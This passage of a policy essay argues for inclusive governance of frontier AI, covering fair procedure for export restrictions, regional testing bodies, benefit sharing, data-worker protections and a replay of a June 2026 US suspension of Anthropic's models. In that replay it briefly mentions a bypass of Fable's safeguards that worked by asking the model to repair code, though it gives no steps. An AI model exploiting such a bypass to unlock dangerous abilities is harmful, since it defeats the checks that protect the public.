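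The accounts differ on what the chemist must do next. In Waldron's, she owes the neighbours a hearing and a real part in the decision, but not necessarily a veto each. If 19 households agreed after a fair meeting, the last one would have been outvoted without losing its rank. Metz is more demanding. He prefers a politics in which elected representatives belong to no party and seek unanimous agreement, so he would probably want the chemist to keep talking to the last household. This takes minorities seriously, but it could also let one stubborn neighbour keep a good drug from thousands of patients.

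Metz's discussion of South African land reform is useful for judging the payment. Some white South Africans say that they owe nothing because black South Africans would be poorer if whites had never come. Metz doesn't address whether this is true, but he rejects the comparison. He asks instead how wealth would be distributed if the settlers had met their obligations on arrival, for example by sharing their technology, the profits of mining, and political power. By the same reasoning, the chemist can't settle the matter by showing that her drug made the street richer than it would have been without her.

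The same problem arises when AI developers impose risks without consent and promise that everyone will benefit. Leaving poor countries better off than they would be without AI is too low a standard, because those countries can reasonably compare their position with one in which the developers had asked them first and shared both the gains and the decisions.

### A state that refuses inspection

A government uses an automated system to decide who gets food aid, and the system wrongly cuts off thousands of people who belong to one minority. Journalists who report this go to prison. When an international team asks to test the software, the president replies that inspection would insult the nation's dignity.

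Kant offers the president a little support. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he wrote that no state should forcibly interfere in the constitution and government of another. But testing software interferes far less than overthrowing a government does. In Waldron's terms, the citizens who lost their food had a right to a hearing, and the president denies them the hearing he demands from foreigners. Fanon offers him little support either, because he warned in *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961) that a new national elite could simply take the colonisers' place.

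Metz sets group rights aside, so in his theory the government has no dignity of its own to defend. He permits coercion against wrongdoers when it is necessary to protect or compensate their victims and proportionate to the wrong. This standard supports pressing hard for an inspection, but not punishing the country for the sake of punishment or imposing trade sanctions that make food even more expensive for the people the system cut off.

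The president would have a better argument if the inspectors came from countries that accept no inspection themselves, or if he suspected them of spying. American intelligence did use the UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to spy on the Iraqi government. Both concerns are good reasons to ask for different inspectors and equal terms. But if the president then refused a team from Ghana and Uruguay, under rules that their own governments accept, it would be hard to believe that his objection was about dignity.

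### Objections and replies

Macklin (2003), in *Dignity is a useless concept*, argues that appeals to dignity are either vague restatements of clearer ideas or mere slogans. In her view dignity means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. She was writing about medical ethics, but a similar problem arose in law in 2008, when Canada's Supreme Court stopped using human dignity as its test for discrimination because it found the concept abstract and hard to apply.

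Some replies to Macklin are weak. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate, finds that several critics misread her claim. Waldron suggests that she was annoyed with Catholics who used the word "dignity" to oppose stem-cell research, but even if she was, that doesn't show she was wrong.

*Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* makes the better point that if dignity were only autonomy, voluntary slavery and dire poverty wouldn't by themselves offend it. Hardly anyone except some libertarians would accept that conclusion. Barclay also replies, using the case of patients whom staff treat as social inferiors. According to BioEdge, she argues that respecting people's autonomy is not the same as treating them with dignity. A diplomat could easily be treated the same way. An African delegate might receive every document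 and cast a free vote, while the chair gives her the last two minutes of the session and nobody answers her. The others would have respected her autonomy without treating her as an equal.

Macklin is still right that the word "dignity" alone is of little use to someone drafting a rule. A campaigner who says a chip quota offends dignity should say whether officials owed people an explanation, an appeal or something else.

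Another worry is that talk of dignity protects governments from scrutiny, as the president's excuse shows. Even so, it is safer to give every state the same formal standing than to discount the claims of governments that don't answer to their people, because somebody would have to decide which governments those are. If the US government decided, it would again be judging which countries are fit to speak for themselves. But a state's formal standing should never count as an answer to a complaint from its own citizens.

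The hardest objection is that survival matters more than dignity. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let its air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006, holding that the state may not intentionally kill innocent passengers and crew, even if they are about to die anyway. If dignity is that absolute, governments might have to abandon a measure that would save millions because it wronged a few.

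The court's ruling was about deliberate killing, though, and containment seldom requires anything like it. People may die because a government withholds a model, but the government doesn't aim at their deaths. Metz's contrast between kidnapping and quarantine is a closer comparison. Both can involve locking an innocent person in a room. A kidnapper who does it for ransom degrades the victim, while a health officer who does it to stop a deadly disease may be limiting the person's rights without violating them.

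Metz's more exact principle is stricter than his example. It allows force against someone with a fatal infection if she refuses to isolate herself, which suggests that officials should ask her to isolate before they confine her. Likewise, a country that is willing to guard its servers should be asked to do so before it faces a ban.

### When containment offends dignity

In a well-run quarantine, doctors tell the patient what disease they suspect and let her ask for another test. They feed her, perhaps replace her lost wages, and let her go when she is no longer infectious. A kidnapper who took the same person to the same room would owe her far more than this and would give her none of it. The differences between the two suggest four conditions under which containment conflicts with dignity:

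1. **No reasons given.** The people who lose access never learn why, or hear only that it is a matter of security. A confidential or delayed explanation can be enough if the danger requires it.
2. **No way to contest.** Nobody outside the deciding body can challenge its evidence or its choice of whom to exclude. The body must also be able to change its mind, because a hearing that can't affect the result is a courtesy.
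3. **No end date.** The restriction lasts until the people who imposed it feel like lifting it. Some dangers won't expire on schedule, but officials can still set a date on which the restriction lapses unless they justify it again.
4. **No return for what is given up.** People sacrifice something valuable for everyone's safety and get no fair share of what the restriction makes possible. Greater safety is part of the return. It may be the whole of it when the loss is small.

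Any one of these is a ground for complaint, but how serious each is depends on the case. Hardly anyone needs compensation for losing a chatbot for two days, but a ten-year limit on a country's hospitals would be hard to justify without it. The right to contest is the most important of the four where power is very unequal, because without it the stronger party can give reasons that nobody tests, renew the restriction every year, and decide for itself what counts as a fair return.

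None of the conditions requires anyone to hand over a dangerous model. A government could refuse to export a system that designs viruses, publish its general reasons, have an independent panel review the refusal each year, and supply the vaccines that the system helps to develop. Zambians would still not have the model, but they could dispute the decision, and if they won, the government would have to change it.

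## What inclusive governance of frontier AI would require

A right to dispute a refusal is worth little to a Zambian if no body will hear her case, nobody has tested the model in her country, and her government has nothing to bargain with. The complaints about the AI safety regime lead to five requirements:

1. Countries that must live with safety decisions have a share in making them.
2. People who lose access to models or chips get notice, reasons, a review and an end date.
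3. Local testers can examine AI systems in the places and languages in which people use them.
4. Countries that accept restrictions get a guaranteed share of the technology's gains.
5. Workers and communities get fair terms for the labour and data they supply.

Proposals exist for all of these. Most lack funding, and the proposals on access depend on the US government agreeing to limit its own powers.

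### A share in decisions

The international network of testing institutes could probably change fastest, since it has only ten members and they choose for themselves which languages and dangers to test. They could invite the African Union, ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states) and a Latin American body to nominate one voting member each. The existing ten could outvote the three newcomers, so each region should also have the right to add one test a year to the joint programme. An African member could then add a test of medical translation into Tigrinya even if the others objected.

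This is only an idea so far. Orembo, like Segun and colleagues, wants African evidence to shape international testing, but neither proposes voting rules. Putting the idea into practice would require a few salaries and some computing time. Its weakness is that a region without its own testers would have little to add to the programme.

A vote would matter less at the UN's Global Dialogue, which makes no binding rules. Delegates would gain more if testing institutes and leading developers had a duty to reply to them. Before the 2027 meeting in New York, the co-chairs could list what governments asked for in Geneva and ask the institutes and developers to answer each request in writing. Poorer governments would also need help to use the answers. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, wants support for governments that can't afford to send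 anyone or have no expert to work out a position. Sending two specialists from each of 100 governments, at perhaps $7,500 a person, would cost $1.5 million.

Schoemaker's main concern is the Global Digital Compact, a set of UN commitments on digital technology that governments adopted by consensus in 2024 and will review in 2027. The president of the General Assembly appoints the co-facilitators who run the review, and much depends on how widely they define its scope. A narrow review would check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, while a wide one could judge the testing network, Pax Silica, China's WAICO and similar clubs by the same expectations, with every affected country present. He fears that officials may settle the scope before the next secretary-general takes office on 1 January 2027, when almost nobody is paying attention.

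He also recommends peer review, in which governments examine one another's conduct, as they do for human rights in the UN's Universal Periodic Review. This would cost much less than a new institution. But a government can skip its review, as the United States did with its human rights review in November 2025, and friendly governments can praise each other. A wide review of the Compact could embarrass its members for excluding other countries, but couldn't force them to admit any.

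### Fair procedure when access is refused

The June 2026 order was an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the US Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a particular company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The government doesn't publish them, according to Just Security, which calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Secrecy makes much more sense when officials want to stop a sale to one suspicious buyer, whom a public notice would warn, than when they withdraw a product from every foreigner in the world.

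Under a fairer procedure, officials could still issue an order at once in an emergency, but they would have to notify the affected users immediately and publish their general reasons within 72 hours. A panel with access to the secret evidence would hear the users' side and uphold, narrow or cancel the order within ten days of receiving the reasons. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials justified it again.

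The ten days are a guess at how long testers need, but the other limits have precedents. GCSP notes that New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident, and that a US executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary scheme that lets officials examine a new model for up to 30 days before release. A government should be able to explain an order in about the time a company has to report an incident.

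The same law could create an access list for models that are too dangerous to sell openly, such as Mythos. Any country could join by meeting published terms. These might require it to check the identity of every organisation that uses the model, keep logs, report misuse promptly and prosecute anyone who resells access. The European Union similarly lets companies send personal data freely to countries whose privacy laws it judges adequate. Argentina and Uruguay qualified years ago, so the EU's list isn't only for rich countries. But the assessments are slow, and few poor countries have passed one. If only a government with a large cybersecurity agency could meet the terms for Mythos, the list would exclude much the same countries as the old chip tiers did.

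Anthropic's request for a fair statutory process covers part of this, but the company did not ask that its foreign customers have a right to appeal. A panel and its staff would probably cost a few million dollars a year. The main weakness is political. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual American requirements for notice, public comment and judicial review, and an administration that values this freedom is unlikely to give it up at the request of Zambians.

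### Regional testing bodies

In some African languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", and an AI system could easily fail to recognise that she may need medical care quickly. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave this example in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A midwife who speaks the language would think of testing this phrase, which a laboratory in London would probably overlook.

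The network's founders are research groups, including Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the technical university IIT Madras, and ITS Rio in Brazil. They planned five projects for the first year: tests in several languages, a classification of gender-related harms, advice for public buyers, better evaluation methods, and a study of whether AI tools help clinicians. As independent researchers, they can report on government uses of AI that a ministry would rather not discuss, such as a police camera, but they can't make a developer cooperate. Just before the launch, leading AI companies had promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual benchmarks, as part of the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments. Amir Banifatemi, who oversees responsible AI at the technology firm Cognizant, told the meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Microsoft's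 offer of infrastructure investment and data is useful, but the network will then have to test products from a company that supports it.

An African institute would have more official weight. Orembo wants one regional body under the African Union, because few of the continent's 54 countries could staff their own. Segun and colleagues would have the institute test models made in Africa, assess frontier models and advise governments. The grading would be manageable. Putting the 699 prompts from the safety institutes' joint exercise to one model in 25 African languages would produce about 17,500 answers. At three minutes each, grading them would take one person 874 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Translation would add to this, and each new model tested would need more grading.

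Computing power and access would cost more. Segun and colleagues report that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so an institute would struggle to run large automated tests. Like Kenya, it would also have to ask developers for early access. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the task force that became its institute. Raising a tenth of that would take about £180,000 from each of the African Union's 55 members. The Union hasn't set up such a body, and it relies on foreign donors for much of its existing work. The closest equivalent is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, a project of the Global Center on AI Governance, which is another founder of the New Delhi network.

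In October 2025, under Malaysia's chairmanship, ASEAN's leaders agreed to create a regional AI safety network. Singapore, which already belongs to the international network, could share methods and results between the two. But ASEAN works by consensus and seldom binds its members, so the regional network will probably produce guidance long before it produces tests whose results governments must act on.

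At the New Delhi launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras noted that several such networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate. Testers who speak the right languages are scarce. Africa alone has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane, a research group devoted to them, works on 50. The networks could at least agree on which of them will cover Swahili, so that two don't translate the same prompts.

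### Ways to share the benefits

Benefit sharing can take several forms, and those that give a country the most capability generally also carry the most risk.

| Option | What a country gets | What it gives up in security | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | A hosted model for hospitals, schools or cyberdefence | More users who could misuse the model or copy its abilities | The supplier can still switch it off |
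| Computing power | Chips at home, or reserved time in a data centre abroad | Owners can resell chips or train unsafe models on them. Reserved time is easier to monitor | Chips need electricity and engineers |
| Money | Grants for training, testing and local products | Very little directly | Donors may not pay, or may stop |
| Differentiated prices | Cheaper subscriptions in poorer countries | Misuse on a large scale also becomes cheaper | No help to people without internet access |

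Distillation is copying a model's abilities through ordinary access, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of this. Suppliers can watch for it much more easily among 20 hospitals than among a million anonymous accounts, so guaranteed access for named public institutions is a reasonable compromise. An AI developer could promise a country's hospitals a fixed amount of use at a stated price, with six months' notice before access ends, in a contract like those that bind vaccine makers under the influenza agreement.

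António Guterres's $3 billion Global Fund for AI was still only a proposal in September 2026. At $30,000 each, it would buy 100,000 advanced GPUs, with nothing left for buildings or power. Financial Express cites estimates that leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and in some cases more than a million. The fund therefore couldn't give the Global South a frontier developer of its own, but it could pay 30,000 testers, translators and engineers $10,000 a year for ten years, which might be a better use of the money.

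Companies already vary their prices when they expect to gain customers. In August 2025, OpenAI launched a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India at 399 rupees a month, or less than $5. That price is much closer than the standard $20 to what Kenya's envoy Philip Thigo has requested. But OpenAI chose the country and the price, and can change both. A discount also doesn't help people who are offline, and Okolo and Raji put internet access in low-income countries at 27%.

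The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would go beyond all four options. It suggests that only a joint international laboratory should develop and run very high-risk AI. The dangerous weights would stay in one guarded place, and member countries could share the results. This proposal is the least likely to happen soon, because the American and Chinese governments would have to hand over their companies' most valuable projects.

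### Fair terms for workers and language communities

Collective bargaining lets workers negotiate pay and conditions together through a union. Kenyan law requires an employer to recognise a union once it represents a simple majority of the staff eligible to join. A majority is hard to reach in an industry that relies on short contracts, and a mass layoff like Sama's in April 2026 can eliminate one in a day. A contractor also controls only part of what workers need to negotiate, because its client sets the price and the deadline and often supplies the software.

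A better arrangement would include the companies that commission data work, such as OpenAI and Meta. In 2013, after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands signed a binding safety agreement with unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined. Independent engineers inspected the factories, brands had to make sure suppliers could afford repairs, and unions could take a brand to arbitration. A similar agreement for data work could set minimum pay, limit hours spent on disturbing material, and provide medical care that continues after the job ends. If the commissioning companies signed, their obligations would still apply if the work moved from Nairobi to Manila.

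Content moderators from several countries formed a global union alliance in Nairobi in April 2025, and the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance want companies held responsible for abuses in their data supply chains. Higher pay would cost developers very little, as OpenAI's contracts with Sama showed, but long-term psychiatric care could cost considerably more, so the parties should agree in advance who pays for it. No leading AI developer has publicly signed anything like the Bangladesh agreement. Clothing brands signed it under intense public pressure after a highly visible disaster, whereas harm to data labellers is easy to overlook.

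Communities can also set terms for their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of speech from volunteers in about ten days and used it to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It allows others to use the recordings only if Māori people benefit. Another community might ask for payment or a working product in its own language. This approach works best for speech that nobody has recorded yet, and it can't recover text that companies have already copied from the web.

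### Buying power and minerals

Developers have little commercial reason to accept any of these requirements, so poorer countries need leverage. The Strategic Foresight Group proposes what it calls demand-side governance, in which countries that import AI decide what may be sold or used within their borders. They could require certificates, insurance or a risk assessment before a ministry buys a system. The group argues that countries with large markets, such as Brazil and South Africa, can influence developers this way without building frontier models.

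Smaller countries would have to buy AI systems together. Latin American governments have done this with vaccines since the late 1970s, through a regional fund that combines their orders to get a lower price. Segun and colleagues propose a yearly African Union forum that would similarly negotiate with technology companies for fair terms and better security. A developer might ignore Malawi's health ministry if it alone demanded tests in Chichewa, but would be more likely to listen if 20 ministries refused to buy any diagnostic system that an African institute hadn't tested.

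The supplier could respond by offering one of the 20 a free year, which might break up the group. Ministries also need an acceptable alternative, because if they refuse a system, patients may get nothing. And purchasing rules apply only to official purchases, so a nurse in Blantyre can use a free chatbot on her phone whatever her ministry has decided.

Speakers at the launch of the group's report also discussed using minerals to bargain for fair deals, according to ICT4Peace. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies 70% of cobalt, according to the World Economic Forum (2025), and the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, lists manganese and rare earths among Africa's other reserves. Congo showed some power over the market in 2025, when it pushed up the price of cobalt by suspending exports and later replacing the ban with quotas.

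Restricting mineral exports would still be a clumsy way to put pressure on AI companies. Cobalt goes mainly into batteries. The IMF (2025) expects data centres to need more than half a million tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon a year by 2030, but only about 2% of world demand. If copper producers cut exports, makers of cars and power cables would suffer too, and a rich data-centre company could outbid most of them for what was left. A country that mines a mineral may also not control its supply. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, reports that China refines over 90% of the world's gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths, so an African government that wanted to withhold refined manganese from American buyers would usually need China's cooperation. Minerals may be more useful for securing a share of local processing, or a data centre that must serve local users, than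 for influencing how a company tests its models.

### AI sovereignty as a strategy

A country can also try to depend less on foreign suppliers. The June order gave this idea new supporters in India, where organisations had only just gained access to Mythos for cyberdefence. Neehar Pathare, who runs the security company 63SATS Cybertech, told Financial Express that the American decision had created a "dangerous asymmetry of defence". India's government was already building a national computing network and supporting local models.

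Paras Chopra, founder of the Indian laboratory Lossfunk, called matching the best American models "a compute and funding game", and experts told Financial Express that it would take tens of billions of dollars over several years. Talent is just as hard to secure. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top AI talent moves abroad, much of it to the United States. India might decide that independence is worth the cost, but Ghana would have to take the money from hospitals and schools, and would probably still depend on American chips.

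Open-weight models are a cheaper way for a country to gain some control over the AI it uses. The chips for a server with eight advanced GPUs, which can run many good models, would cost about $240,000. A health ministry could adapt a downloaded model to local languages and keep patients' data in the country. It would need engineers to maintain the system, and it would have to do the filtering and monitoring that a commercial supplier normally does. Even a model that lags behind Mythos would help the ministry negotiate with suppliers, because losing one would do less damage.

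In The Global, Schoemaker advises countries too small to do this alone to collaborate within their region. Several East African governments could share a data centre and a team of engineers, for example. If the data centre were in Nairobi, Uganda would depend partly on Kenya, so the partners would need their own rules on notice and withdrawal. A country that built a powerful model would also take on the duties it now demands of others, because its neighbours wouldn't have agreed to the risk of an accident, just as Zambians haven't agreed to that risk from OpenAI's models.

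### Replaying the June 2026 order

Suppose the procedure for refusing access and the open access list had been law when the US government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and India and Britain had already been on the list.

On Friday 12 June, the order arrives at 5:21 p.m., as it did in reality, and the rules allow it. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the best reason for allowing it: if a bypass might unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. But the rules limit the order to people or functions connected to the danger. Anthropic understood the bypass to consist of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Officials could therefore suspend code repair for all users of the public model and leave translation and teaching available. If engineers couldn't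 separate the functions that night, Fable would go down for everyone until they could.

A ban on foreigners would be impossible, because a user's nationality doesn't affect whether the bypass of Fable's safeguards works. Indian and British organisations that used Mythos for defence would keep it unless officials had evidence against them. Mythos already had fewer restrictions than Fable, so the bypass would give them little.

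On Saturday 13 June, Commerce officials notify every government on the access list. They show the bypass in confidence to Britain's testing institute, which examined Fable's safeguards before release and could start checking the claim that weekend.

On Monday 15 June, the 72 hours end and officials publish their general reasons. In reality, outsiders read the letter the next day because Bloomberg had obtained it. Harvard Law Review found that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and didn't explain what such users could do with the models. To defend the order in public, officials would have had to explain why a rule about those countries applied to a hospital in Leeds.

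From 16 to 25 June, the panel tries the bypass on Fable and gives the same code to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models, to check Anthropic's claim that they can find the same flaws without a bypass. Ten days would be tight but realistic. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to analyse and approve Fable. Foreign customers could send the panel evidence of how the suspension was harming them. In the actual case, the company Legion Legaltech had to sue the government on 23 June to challenge the order.

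If the panel confirmed Anthropic's claim, it could replace the suspension with a filter, and all of Fable would be back on 26 June, five days earlier than it actually returned. But a fair procedure can also reduce access, because the panel might conclude that GPT-5.5 was too dangerous and recommend restricting it as well.

The organisations that regained Mythos on Friday 26 June run or protect American critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Under the access list, the government would not be able to readmit an American power company while keeping out an Indian one that met the same terms.

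**Tuesday 30 June.** Officials could still warn that they might restrict the models again, but a new order would need new reasons and a new review.

Any restriction left over from June would lapse on Sunday 12 July unless officials renewed it with reasons. This deadline would have mattered most to the foreign organisations that used Mythos. They were still waiting when the controls ended, and the deadline would at least have given them an answer.

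Some steps would have been slower. Officials would have spent part of the first evening working out which function was dangerous, and part of the weekend writing down their reasons. If the bypass had been more complicated, the panel might have asked for more tests and kept code repair switched off well into July. A government that had found a real and urgent danger could accept these delays, because the order would already be in force.

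### Secrets, capture and the bill

Published reasons can help attackers, so officials would need a general version for the public and a detailed one for the panel. Each additional reader of the detailed version makes a leak more likely. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten readers and 39% with 50. This is a good argument against showing the details of a dangerous bypass to all UN members, but it doesn't justify choosing only Americans, since a panel of ten could include scientists from Britain, India and Kenya at no greater risk.

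Governments could also misuse their new powers. A government that jails its critics might use a seat on a testing body to learn about surveillance tools, or to block a test of its own welfare system. A vote on the programme therefore shouldn't bring automatic access to dangerous results, and no state should be able to veto tests of the systems it uses on its own citizens. The US government isn't a neutral judge either. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the defence secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and the company was fighting him in court when the June order arrived. None of the evidence shows that the order was retaliation, but without reasons or a review, a customer in Accra couldn't tell whether it was that or a safety measure.

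Membership can become tokenistic even when everyone means well. A sensible check is to ask each year which test, text or decision changed because of a new member. If Kenya's representative, for example, can't name one after three years, the other members should give her staff, model access or control over part of the programme, rather than just adding another seat.

Testing also needs funding, and developers are the obvious source because they profit from the models and create the need to test them. Companies already pay half the running costs of the influenza network, so there is a precedent. But a tester that depends on one company's goodwill may hesitate to publish bad results. A compulsory fee based on each developer's revenue and paid into a common fund would reduce that risk, because a company couldn't punish an institute by withholding its share. However, American and Chinese authorities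 would have to collect most of the money, and neither has offered to do so. Developers would probably also pass some of the cost on to their customers, including those in poor countries.
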